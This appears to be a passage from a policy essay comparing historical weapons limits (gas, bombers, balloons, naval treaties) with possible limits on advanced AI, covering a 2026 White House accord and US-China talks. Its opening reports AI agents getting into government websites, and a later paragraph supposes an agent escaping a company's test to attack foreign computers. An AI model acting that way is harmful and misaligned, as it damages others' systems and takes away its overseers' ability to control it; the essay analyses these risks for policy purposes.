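A weapon that its owner cannot control is worth less, so governments may come to value advanced AI less as they see it fail. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that AI agents made by OpenAI got into an Australian government portal and several US government websites in 2026, and that similar reports about other developers followed. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after such incidents. The company did this without a treaty or any threat from a rival, but said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

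The American government responded by asking companies to supervise themselves better. Under the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Each company also promised to bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and does not limit how capable a model may be.

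Militaries have usually responded to unreliable weapons by improving them or changing how they use them. Britain found better ways to deliver gas after its own gas blew back at Loos, and it chose larger targets for its bombers after the Butt Report found that their bombing was inaccurate. But unreliability has made a limit easier to accept at least once. The missile defences of the early 1970s worked so poorly that the United States and the Soviet Union lost little by restricting them.

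Gas that blew back hurt a few battalions, and armies learned from it. Scher and colleagues argue that AI, by contrast, will become harder to control as it becomes more capable, and that a serious enough failure would leave nobody able to correct it. In the simple game, k would then rise along with v, and a government might hold back out of self-interest. Some people in the industry share this worry. VOA quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. But Trump still called the technology "almost completely good" in November, so the incidents do not seem to have lowered its value to him by much.

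### Shared danger as a substitute for retaliation

Fear of an accident that harms everyone might restrain governments, as fear of gas did in the Second World War. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

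The threat of retaliation restrained Britain and Germany because each could avoid the other's bombs by withholding its own. A shared danger from AI would restrain governments in the same way only if each believed that its own AI was dangerous too. Bessent instead described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On that view, the danger is a reason to develop AI faster, and governments felt much the same about bombers in the early 1930s.

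The incident channel may be more useful than the comparison suggests. The apparently mistaken German bombing of London in 1940 led to a British raid on Berlin. An AI agent that escaped from a company's test and attacked foreign computers could just as easily be mistaken for a deliberate attack by a government. A quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation, without limiting what either country builds.

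By early December neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems may become. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that the two armed forces were slowly working towards an agreement to prevent accidents. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year.

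### Rules made before the value is known

The usual advantage of an early rule applies to superintelligence, since no army has such a system in service. Scher and colleagues also argue for acting early because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which would require more intrusive inspections.

Early rules on balloons, gas shells and blinding lasers were easy to accept because governments expected little from those weapons. Governments formed a very high opinion of AI before they had seen what it could do in war. In the earlier version of the game with an untested weapon, uncertainty helped a ban because the average estimate of the weapon's value was low enough for the threat of retaliation to outweigh it. A government with a high estimate will refuse a limit even if the true value later turns out to be small.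 Scharre and Lamberth expect perceptions to become more accurate as armed forces use AI, but they warn that by then it may be too deeply embedded to remove.

They advise drafters of early rules to aim at what a weapon is meant to do, because technical details change. A FLOP limit is such a detail, and the falling cost of training shows the risk of relying on one. But a rule about intentions would be easy to evade, just as a state can evade the laser protocol by saying its lasers are meant to target optical equipment. Scher and colleagues try to avoid both problems by letting members change the thresholds later, under a council that the United States and China would lead at first. Either country could then press for a higher limit, much as the 1930 escalator clause let navies build more when a rival did.

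Drafters sometimes made a rule acceptable by giving it an end date, as with the balloon ban and the pause in building battleships. Governments would probably accept a pause in AI training more easily if it had an end date than if it could last decades. But an end date also gives governments an easy chance to leave, as several did with the balloon ban and Japan did with the naval limits.
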